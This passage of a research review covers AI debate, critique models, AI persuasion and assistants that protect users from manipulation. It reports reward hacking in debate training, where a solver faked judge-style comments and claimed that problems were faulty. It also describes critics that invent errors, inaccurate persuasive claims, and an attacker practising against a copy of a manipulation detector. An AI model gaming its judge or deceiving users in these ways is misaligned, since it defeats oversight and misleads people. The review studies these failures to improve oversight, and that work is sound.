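Results from some panels of model judges suggest, worryingly, that wrong positions can be more persuasive than right ones. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 copies, the only judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer adopted the right one just 17.7% of the time, even though the right judges had been more confident. When the panels had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

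The pattern appeared when judges argued with one another, not when debaters argued before a judge, so it doesn't show that lies generally win. It also reversed in panels of different models, where wrong judges in the minority switched more often than right ones. Copies told to hold a false belief may also have followed their instructions more stubbornly. A simpler reading is that judges on a panel of identical models drift toward the majority whether or not it is right. Mixed panels of seven improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, but their members also had different invented backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from mixing models.

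Neither people nor models are consistently better judges. Khan and colleagues' human judges beat their model judges by 12 points on stories that neither had read. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judges were about as accurate as people on COVID-19 claims, and more accurate, at 78.5%, when given the backgrounds and beliefs of particular participants. Models have an advantage when their training data contains the answer, but they also need a debate least in those cases.

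### Training models to win

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. But the original proposal was to train debaters by rewarding them for winning, which also gives them many chances to discover a judge's weaknesses.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to report that training models to win debates made judges more accurate. An earlier attempt had produced no significant gain. In the 2024 study, debaters argued about stories hidden from the judge and had to defend an assigned answer that was wrong half the time.

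In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF except that an AI supplies the judgments. In the ordinary version, a solver called Alice wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic called Bob, which argued that the solution was wrong and received the remaining share. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress.

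Without Bob, Alice's accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6% and then fell while her reward kept rising. She had begun to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. She wrote with unearned authority, claimed that problems were faulty, and added comments made to look like the judge's own. The judge also became more careless, and its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

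With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small. The stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall and so cannot stop training in time.

The method worked only after the researchers limited Bob's criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. Before that, his criticisms grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour length. But a short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A critic that wins nearly every debate would be easy to notice, but one that wins only the debates it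 should lose would be much harder to catch without knowing the answers.

The reward also shaped the models' behaviour more than their instructions did. The team told some versions of Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, and others to attack as strongly as they could, but after training both groups nitpicked just as relentlessly. Versions of Alice told to give wrong answers soon ignored that instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

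Another team ran a similar experiment in 2026 with smaller models and easier mathematics. Its solver improved, and with a weak judge it improved more in debate than alone. But the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results partly to the easier problems, which left the other team's models little to learn.

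If developers want only the solver's answers, a dishonest critic may be tolerable as long as those answers improve. But people who read the debate to decide what to believe also need the criticisms to be honest, and training made the criticisms worse.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob began to bluff, inventing errors in Alice's work. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy considerably, nearly to the level she had reached with the stronger judge, for whom a reply had made no difference. Rebuttals therefore seem useful mainly when the judge cannot spot a false criticism on its own, which may be why they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

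It is unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and criticisms and selecting those that the judge favoured. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting criticisms as well brought no measurable further benefit. In contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that an untrained critic helped no more than none. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main experiments. It expects that a trained critic might matter more under stronger pressure, once solvers have learned to get past a fixed one.

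Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, tested a game in which a prover breaks a claim into parts and an estimator assigns probabilities to them. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways of helping the judge without giving Alice an opponent. One showed the judge two solutions side by side, and Alice learned to exploit it even faster. The other made her write in short numbered steps, which lowered her peak accuracy and did not stop the later decline. Evidently, a clear layout is not enough if nobody has a reason to attack the argument.

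In a final test, the team trained Bob using the correct answers, which a real critic would not have. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately. But when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were too erratic to learn from. This was harder than Bob's job in an ordinary debate, because he had to defend Alice when she was right as well as refute her when she was wrong.

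## Do assistants help people catch bad arguments?

Christiano thought an assistant could protect its user from a superhuman persuader if the assistant was equally capable. The assistant would have to find the flaw in an argument, and the user would then have to give that argument less weight without becoming suspicious of sound ones. Researchers have mostly studied these steps in separate experiments, and few have checked whether users also come to distrust sound arguments.

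### How persuasive AI has become

People facing an AI persuader alone are at a disadvantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, each person rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

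| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

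The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years. Among people who answered again five to ten months after discussing a policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

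The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. An assistant could similarly shorten or delay messages from unfamiliar AI systems, though this would presumably weaken good arguments as well as bad ones.

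People were very poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that accuracy tends to fall as persuasiveness rises. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Under the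 most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 19% across the whole study.

The false claims don't appear to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not persuade more people. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims.

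This limits what a fact-checking assistant could achieve. An AI could probably do the checking, since the model that Hackenburg and colleagues used to rate claims agreed closely with professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). But removing every false claim would leave the roughly four in five that were accurate, and the persuader could still have chosen those to favour one side.

Fact-checking should help more against conspiracy theories, which usually depend on false claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could both promote and debunk such theories, although debunking produced more of the large changes in belief. Telling the model to provide only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote them. But that instruction was given to the AI doing the persuading, and a reader's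 assistant cannot restrain somebody else's AI.

Assistants can also reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of conversations in which an AI had promoted a conspiracy theory. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports similar success within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. People who discussed their suspicions with an AI ended up believing them less than control groups who either talked to an AI about something else or read a fact sheet. But an assistant that corrects users this way is also persuading them, and they have no better way to check its claims than they had to check the first AI's.

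### Critics that find flaws and invent them

A critique model is an AI trained to point out flaws in a text for a human reader. In an early OpenAI experiment, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked people to list the faults in short summaries of longer passages (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Some participants also saw up to eight criticisms written by a critique model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

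People with this help found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for people without it, and rated the summaries lower. That alone doesn't show that the help was good, because a critic could also convince people of faults that don't exist. So the researchers had some writers produce misleading summaries, each with a deliberately hidden flaw. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it.

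The writers judged 71% of the criticisms from assisted readers to be valid, almost the same as the 73% for unassisted readers. But assisted readers made more criticisms of both kinds. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the percentages imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Those extra invalid criticisms matter to someone deciding whether to trust a text.

Saunders and colleagues also came close to directly testing Christiano's parity claim by having models criticise their own summaries. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to find the remaining faults improved even faster. The trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such as arithmetic and alphabetising words. The researchers also did not know whether the trend would hold for models trained with reinforcement learning, which is how a developer would probably train a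 persuader.

The models could also sometimes identify poor answers without being able to give a convincing criticism of them, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. An assistant with the same limitation might correctly warn its user to distrust an argument but be unable to explain why, so the user would have to take the warning on trust.

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT on code in which paid contractors had planted bugs. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience in Python programming and took about 50 minutes over each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human reviewers' in 63% of cases.

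CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Listing more problems makes a critic more likely to include the real one, but also to include a false one. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete or change them, wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of people without help.

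OpenAI also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, other reviewers read the answer and the criticism, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without criticism, second reviewers lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers by a similar amount only 6% of the time. The comparison makes the critic look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed criticism that was wrong.

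### When help makes people worse

An assistant can do harm if its user stops checking what it says. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a single AI adviser most easily misled people who were uncertain to begin with. Among those who started with the right answer but little confidence in it, 40.7% switched to the wrong one after consulting a single adviser, compared with 11.8% after a debate. Even people who started out confident and right were about twice as likely to be misled by a single adviser as by a debate.

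Among participants with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the sessions, confidence rose about twice as much with a single adviser as with a debate. Someone who uses an assistant might therefore keep a mistaken belief and be less inclined to reconsider it. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer about half the time, so these figures exaggerate the harm a decent assistant would do, but they still suggest what can happen when an assistant is wrong.

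Explanations don't reliably stop people from accepting an AI's wrong recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided.

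Criticisms of code meet that condition more easily. If a critic says that a program fails when a list is empty, a programmer can run it on an empty list. A user would need to know a lot about chickens to check an assistant's claim that an argument about farming understates how much they suffer, and might still disagree about what the facts imply. Elasky and colleagues saw a similar problem in AI judges, which benefited from a critic only when they tested its claims themselves.

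Some designers try to prevent over-reliance by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, this has worked in several simple decision tasks, but three versions of it failed in a study of 373 people assessing the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

The same review describes a monitor that checks claims as people hear them. It helped people distinguish true claims from false ones without noticeably adding to their mental effort, but when it was wrong, it could steer them away from accurate information. Bowman and colleagues found that unreliable help can still be worth having. Its value depends on whether people can tell when to ignore it.

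### Discernment or mere suspicion

A warning can protect people in two very different ways. It may help them recognise bad arguments, or it may make them resist every argument. The difference shows up only if researchers count false alarms (good arguments that people reject) as well as hits (bad arguments that people reject). Suppose, for illustration, that a reader judges 50 bad arguments and 50 good ones:

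| Reader | Hits | False alarms | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| After it, if more discerning | 35 | 10 | 75 |
| After it, if only more suspicious | 35 | 25 | 60 |

The suspicious reader makes as many mistakes as before, but now wrongly rejects more good arguments. If an experiment showed people only the bad arguments, both readers would appear to improve equally, from catching 20 to catching 35.

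*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short notice saying that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some people read the notice and others read nothing, and then all of them discussed politics with an AI instructed to change their minds. The notice cut the AI's effect on opinions roughly in half. It reduced the shift by about 1.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment and a little over 3 in the second, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance.

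People's general trust in AI did not fall significantly, which is some evidence against blanket suspicion. But every conversation involved an AI that was trying to persuade, so the experiments could not show whether people who had read the notice would also resist a balanced and accurate AI. Orchinik and Rand point out that the issues usually had reasonable arguments on both sides. Participants who resisted persuasion were therefore not necessarily resisting bad arguments, and some may have dismissed a good reason to change their minds.

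In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the AI would argue. This made no detectable difference, perhaps because the AI's side became obvious once it started talking. Or people may have discounted whatever it said without looking for what it had left out.

Better evidence on false alarms comes from studies of inoculation, which trains people to recognise manipulation before they meet it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation improved discernment without making people generally distrustful (second row of the table). The evidence comes mainly from static material such as social media posts, not from conversations in which an AI adapts to its listener.

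Recognising a technique may not be enough to judge the claim it accompanies. In five further studies with 7,286 people, teaching participants to spot emotional manipulation made them better at identifying it but no better at telling true claims from false ones, unless they were also prompted to think about accuracy. Like the other techniques that Davidson called symmetric, emotional language can accompany a true claim as easily as a false one.

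### Warnings during a conversation

A warning at the right moment might be more useful than a notice at the start. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built an animated dog that monitors a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user about flattery, favouritism toward a brand and other manipulative behaviour. It runs on a separate model, so detection does not depend on the chatbot itself. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot designed to steer them at preset points.

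People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the dog and 53.7% when it warned them immediately. When they also had to write a response to its warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either of the other rates. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand did not significantly help.

Few participants seemed to recognize the manipulation they were resisting. The researchers asked them to flag manipulative messages, but 80% flagged none, and the immediate warnings did not noticeably change this. Participants flagged only 4% of the flattering messages, yet flattery had the highest compliance rate, at 77%. The warnings may have worked by making people hesitate, not by showing them what was wrong. The result also needs repeating, since each group had only about 30 people. The compliance figures cover only manipulative recommendations, so they don't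 show whether people also hesitated over good ones.

Labels had less effect on shoppers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose books, some with help from a chatbot that tried to sell them sponsored titles. The researchers explicitly warned one group that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled those products "Sponsored". As Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise the results, the labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, and fewer than one in four people noticed that it was steering them. Even after the researchers had fully explained the manipulation, most people kept the book they had chosen, though many may have kept it because they liked it. Perhaps warnings work better in politics because people already have opinions about it, whereas few care strongly which of several unfamiliar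 books they choose.

A warning can also falsely reassure people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes an AI's manipulative tactics during a conversation. The interface could change how much the AI influenced people and what they thought of it, but many continued the conversation without resisting. The researchers worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface whose alerts suggest that it is safe to continue when the user would be better off leaving. Christiano's assistant would partly avoid this problem, since it could read a message first and advise its user not to open it.

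### A persuader that trains against the assistant

Christiano's claim concerns an attacker that knows about the assistant and tries to get past it, which none of these experiments tested. The chatbot in the dog experiment followed a script, and Orchinik and Rand used ready-made models not trained to overcome the warning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) identifies a more basic gap in earlier experiments with people, which did not record how often models used manipulative cues or whether those cues changed anyone's beliefs. Without that information, a developer can't be sure that a detector looks for the most damaging techniques.

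Researchers have optimised AI persuaders against unassisted people. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 drafts and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This is very close to the attack by selection that Christiano had imagined. It added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of openly available models and about 0.6 to that of leading commercial ones. These gains are modest, and they did not test whether an assistant would notice the selection.

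McAleese and colleagues came closest to testing an assistant against people trying to fool it. They asked contractors to write bugs that an existing AI critic would miss in at least one of three attempts, and they updated that critic twice along the way. The bugs became noticeably subtler, but CriticGPT, which was trained on them, still caught more than human reviewers did. This is a small version of the training cycle that Davidson proposed for detecting manipulation, and it gives the parity claim some support. But the attackers were people with limited time, hiding errors in short programs rather than trying to change a reader's mind.

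An AI attacker could make far more attempts. Suppose an assistant catches 90% of manipulative messages, and the attacker has a copy of it to practise on. If the attacker writes 20 versions of a message, and the assistant's misses are independent, at least one version will get through about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). In practice, an assistant that recognises one version will often recognise the others, and the version that gets through may be less persuasive. Keeping the assistant private would make practising harder, but Davidson wanted developers to release their detector to the public, which would give every attacker a copy.

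## Do methods tested on checkable questions work in philosophy?

Most experiments on debate, step-by-step judging and AI critics use questions with known answers, but questions about animals, justice or the far future don't have them. *AI for AI for epistemics*, a post about building AI tools for reasoning, notes that a new account of a concept may clarify it or only feel satisfying, and developers have no obvious way to measure which.

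### Borrowing habits from subjects with answers

Dai raised this problem in 2023 in response to Davidson's proposal for a manipulation detector. He added that some deceptive tactics might be specific to philosophy, in which case a detector's training on other subjects would include no examples of them.

Another participant thought Davidson's approach looked especially promising for philosophy. The usual way to get philosophical help from AI is to teach it to imitate people's reasoning or to write arguments people like, which at best speeds up what people already do. Developers could do better by finding habits of reasoning that work well on questions whose answers people can check, then using those habits on questions whose answers they can't. The participant argued that people's own philosophical ability came from this kind of transfer, because evolution selected them for practical success.

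Bentham's Bulldog describes a more ambitious version from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason by different rules. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions, and another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less well. The developers would see which AIs did best at mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask those AIs philosophical questions.

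Dai agreed that transfer might help, but thought philosophy might partly use a different kind of thinking, which such tests would miss.

Some habits should carry over. An argument that uses "great suffering" in two senses is faulty whether it concerns farming or medicine, and so is one that ignores obvious counterevidence. But other habits may help in one subject and mislead in another. Physics students learn to distrust their intuitions, such as the feeling that heavy objects must fall faster. Shulman's contest could therefore favour an AI that readily gives up an intuition for a simple theory. In ethics, the same AI might accept average utilitarianism and dismiss the objection that the theory can count adding a billion miserable people as an improvement.

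Two AIs could also do equally well on every scientific question and still disagree about animals, so the contest would give no reason to prefer either. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of the best performers, but that wouldn't correct a mistake they all shared.

One reader of Forethought's newsletter thinks the gap between philosophy and checkable subjects is smaller than this suggests, because evidence can make a philosophical claim more or less likely without proving it. This is true of many claims. For instance, research on chickens' nervous systems can help show whether farming causes great suffering, but not how much that suffering should count.

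### When the order of arguments decides the conclusion

Dai returned to the subject in 2025, in the online discussion of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl and colleagues. The safety case relies on people giving mostly correct answers to the simple questions that end debates. Dai worried that debaters would lead judges to questions unlike any the judges had considered. A judge might then give a confused answer, or take a long time to reach a sensible one. A debater might also find an input that made the judge malfunction, much as some prompts make chatbots ignore their rules.

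Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both the safety case and the original debate proposal, broadly agreed. He hoped to find debate rules under which the system would report uncertainty whenever a debate moved too far from the questions people usually get right. He also suggested writing parts of a subject as formal specifications, which people would check on familiar questions and the system could then rely on for part of the work on unfamiliar ones. Dai replied that people have no quick way to become confident in a formal theory of a philosophical problem. He mentioned decision theory and Solomonoff induction, where proposals that looked good at first turned out to have flaws.

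His deeper worry was that philosophy is path dependent, meaning people's conclusions depend on which ideas they happen to accept along the way. Once they accept a wrong idea, it is hard to talk them out of it.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each argument for a claim triples an unbiased reader's odds that it's true, and each argument against cuts them to a third. Two biased readers give half weight to any argument against their current opinion, so it changes their odds by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Both start undecided and read the same ten arguments for the claim and the same ten against, alternating between the two sides. The one who reads a supporting argument first ends up 99.6% sure that the claim is true, while the one who reads an opposing argument first ends up 99.6% sure that it's false. An unbiased reader who started undecided would end up at 50%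 in either case.

Whoever chooses which argument these readers see first therefore decides what they believe, without saying anything false or leaving anything out. So Dai doubts that human philosophy could withstand much "external optimization pressure", such as an AI searching for whatever moves people towards a chosen view. He hopes people would still make progress if left alone, though he doesn't know how they do it.

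The evidence that philosophy works this way is thin. Dai cites the split between analytic and continental philosophy and how confidently academic philosophers disagree. But philosophers would also disagree for generations if the questions were just very hard, and the two traditions partly study different questions. The bias that Deans-Browne and colleagues measured makes such readers plausible, but they measured it in people's ratings, not in whether people changed their minds. Researchers could test the idea more directly by giving students the same philosophical arguments in different orders and comparing their views a year later.

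### Knowing where a theory stops working

Irving was more hopeful about imperfect theories. He pointed out that Newtonian physics is wrong but still works across a very wide range of cases. Dai answered that an AI using it for every physics question would fail disastrously, especially if it had adversaries. He added that people can't say exactly where their philosophical theories hold.

Irving then described what people might do when they can't verify a better theory, even with the help of debate. Suppose they have theory A, which is wrong in some extreme cases, and their AIs have discovered a better theory, B, which people can't verify. People still know roughly how far they have tested A, so a debater can show that a question lies beyond that range without defending B. The system would then decline to answer.

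In physics this works because people can measure how far they are from familiar conditions. At a tenth of the speed of light, Newton's formula gives a momentum only about 0.5% too low, but at nine-tenths, the true momentum is more than twice what the formula gives. A physicist who had never heard of relativity could still warn that nobody had tested the formula at such speeds. People can also notice a problem long before anyone solves it. In 1859, an astronomer reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain, and Einstein explained the shift in 1915.

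Philosophical theories sometimes have limits that people can state just as clearly. If a decision doesn't change how many people exist, average utilitarianism ranks the outcomes as total utilitarianism does, because dividing every total by the same number leaves their order unchanged. An assistant could use the average for these decisions and decline to use it for decisions that change the size of the population, where the two theories can disagree.

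But people often need help with the second kind. For example, a law against factory farming would greatly change how many chickens exist, so the assistant would have to stay silent on that part of the argument, possibly for a long time. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai writes that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which he thinks could take several decades or more.

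Irving called this drawback a capability cap, since the AIs know theory B but people can't use it. He accepted that the plan fails if people need B to survive, for example because rival AIs gain a decisive advantage from it. He thought there was a reasonable chance that people wouldn't need B to survive.

A more serious weakness is that people may not notice when a moral theory has failed. Astronomers saw that Mercury was not where their theory predicted, but people who accepted slavery saw nothing that needed explaining. A tool that relied on their sense of where their moral theory was reliable would have given them confident answers about slavery.

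Irving thought decision theory already showed the right kind of warning signs, because philosophers know of specific games in which the older theories fail, even though no replacement is clearly better than the others. Dai replied that the subject was far more confusing than Irving suggested. Even if Dai is right, warning that a theory may be unreliable takes less understanding than replacing it. Irving's plan therefore seems useful against overconfidence about known problem cases, but much less so against mistakes that nobody suspects.

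### Questions that may have no answer

Martín Soto, another participant, thought Dai had conflated questions whose true answers take a lot of work to find with questions that have no true answer. He put ethics and decision theory in the second group, where people can only weigh their intuitions against one another and decide what they want.

Soto agreed that answers that take a lot of work are a problem for debate, but he expected this to show up sooner in technical subjects than in philosophy, and researchers could look there for solutions that work in any subject. Choosing a bad way to deliberate about ethics might waste most of the value of the future, but Soto considered that a separate problem from making debate work.

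This division of labour makes sense for a developer who wants debate to catch an AI sabotaging research. But someone who asks an assistant whether to trust a moral argument needs protection even if Soto is right about ethics. If there is no true answer, an AI can still lead them to a view they would have rejected after hearing the arguments in a fairer order. The argument may also contain an invalid step, which is a fault whether or not its conclusion can be true.

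It would also be hard to build a tool that treated the two kinds of question differently, because philosophers disagree about which kind ethical questions are. The tool's developers would have to take a position on that dispute to determine whether it should look for an answer to an ethical question or help the user choose one.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that the second possibility might even make things easier. If moral truth depends on what people would value under ideal conditions, it depends on a fact about people, which the blogger thinks an AI could verify. But nobody can put a person under ideal conditions to check. Path dependence makes this harder still. The two readers who heard the same twenty arguments ended up with opposite views, and neither is obviously the view a person would hold under ideal conditions.

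### What wins when neither side is right

Judges can get a debate about a story wrong, but researchers can tell when they do. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) examined what decides debates on subjective questions before their experiment with 507 people.

The researchers began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, plus some matters of opinion such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and the researchers treated a model's most frequent answer as its belief. They dropped a question if rewording it changed any model's answer, which left 145. Each model then debated every other model, and each debater took three turns of about 200 words. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates and was told to stay objective.

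The verdict depended most on which side of the question a debater argued. When both debaters wrote at the same time, each pair argued each question twice, swapping sides, and the judge saw the arguments in both orders, giving 24 verdicts per question. On average, the more popular side won 84.5% of these verdicts, compared with about 58% if the judge had chosen at random. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior opinion explains much of this, but they didn't measure that opinion. One side may also have had better arguments, particularly in the easier dilemmas.

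The judge's consistency was lower, at 77.7%, with a single adviser instead of a debate. An opponent may have protected the judge from one-sided persuasion or made it easier for the judge to keep its initial opinion. Nobody can tell which happened without correct answers to check against.

Speaking last also helped when the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying. The second speaker won these debates significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings. Skill mattered too, as o3 won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates.

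All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge had probably learned from much of the same text as the debaters and may simply have shared their opinions. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to look only at questions on which the judge and the debater disagreed before the debate.

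GPT-5 then compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without being told which were which. It rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. The debaters therefore won more often with the arguments that GPT-5 considered worse. At least one of the two judges, and possibly both, must have judged quality poorly.

When Carro and colleagues told debaters that the judge held a contrary opinion, the debaters often switched sides to match it. A developer who let debaters choose their positions and trained them to win might therefore get two systems competing to agree with the judge.

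### Grading philosophical critiques

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by grading arguments rather than conclusions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They point out that philosophers rarely settle a large debate but often agree that a particular objection is important, or that it misses its target. For example, the objection that utilitarianism has trouble with infinite worlds is fair against someone who proposes the theory without restriction, but almost irrelevant against someone who has limited it to finite worlds.

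The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory and politics. For each critique, human raters scored how central the point it attacked was, how much it weakened that point, whether its claims were correct and how clear it was. They also gave each critique an overall score from 0 to 1.

One text claims to derive an "ought" from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is plausible but mistaken, because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. They gave between 0.95 and 1 to another critique, which correctly locates the "ought" in the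 second premise, since calling all of her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. The AI model Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9 and called it "excellent".

To compare models, Cooper and colleagues checked whether each one ranked critiques of the same text in the same order as Cooper did. A model received a penalty only when it put two critiques in the wrong order, and the penalty was the difference between Cooper's scores for them. For example, reversing critiques that she had scored 0.9 and 0.2 led to a penalty of 0.7.

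| Judge | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random ordering | 0.173 |

The best model's loss was slightly less than half that of random guessing. None of these models is newer than August 2025, and later ones probably do better, because scores generally rose with a model's overall ability.

This pattern gives the transfer proposal some support, but another result counts against it. Developers train models to reason at length mainly on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. Letting a model reason this way before it judged a critique made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes were small compared with the uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that skills learned on checkable problems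 don't carry over to conceptual ones. Some of the comparisons only switched the reasoning on or off in a single model, so they can't show how training had already changed its judgment. But pairs of models with different training also differed only slightly.

The human standard has its own weaknesses. Six people, including four who co-wrote the paper, provided all 1,458 ratings. Cooper rated all but five of the critiques, and at least 444 have only one rater. The raters didn't see who had written a critique, although they could often guess. When their scores differed widely, they discussed why and could add a revised rating, but kept the original. Cooper also reviewed her largest disagreements with the best AI judges. This would have caught some of her mistakes, but it may also have moved the standard towards the models' ratings.

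The raters agreed closely about Aunt Dahlia, where the mistake is logical. They agreed less about the strength of a critique of approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they approve of. Four raters gave it strength scores from 0.55 to 0.94, though their overall scores were between 0.27 and 0.35. Models could also do well without understanding the critiques, since long ones written by the researchers were nearly always good and those written by AI were disproportionately weak.

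### How far experts and AI judges agree

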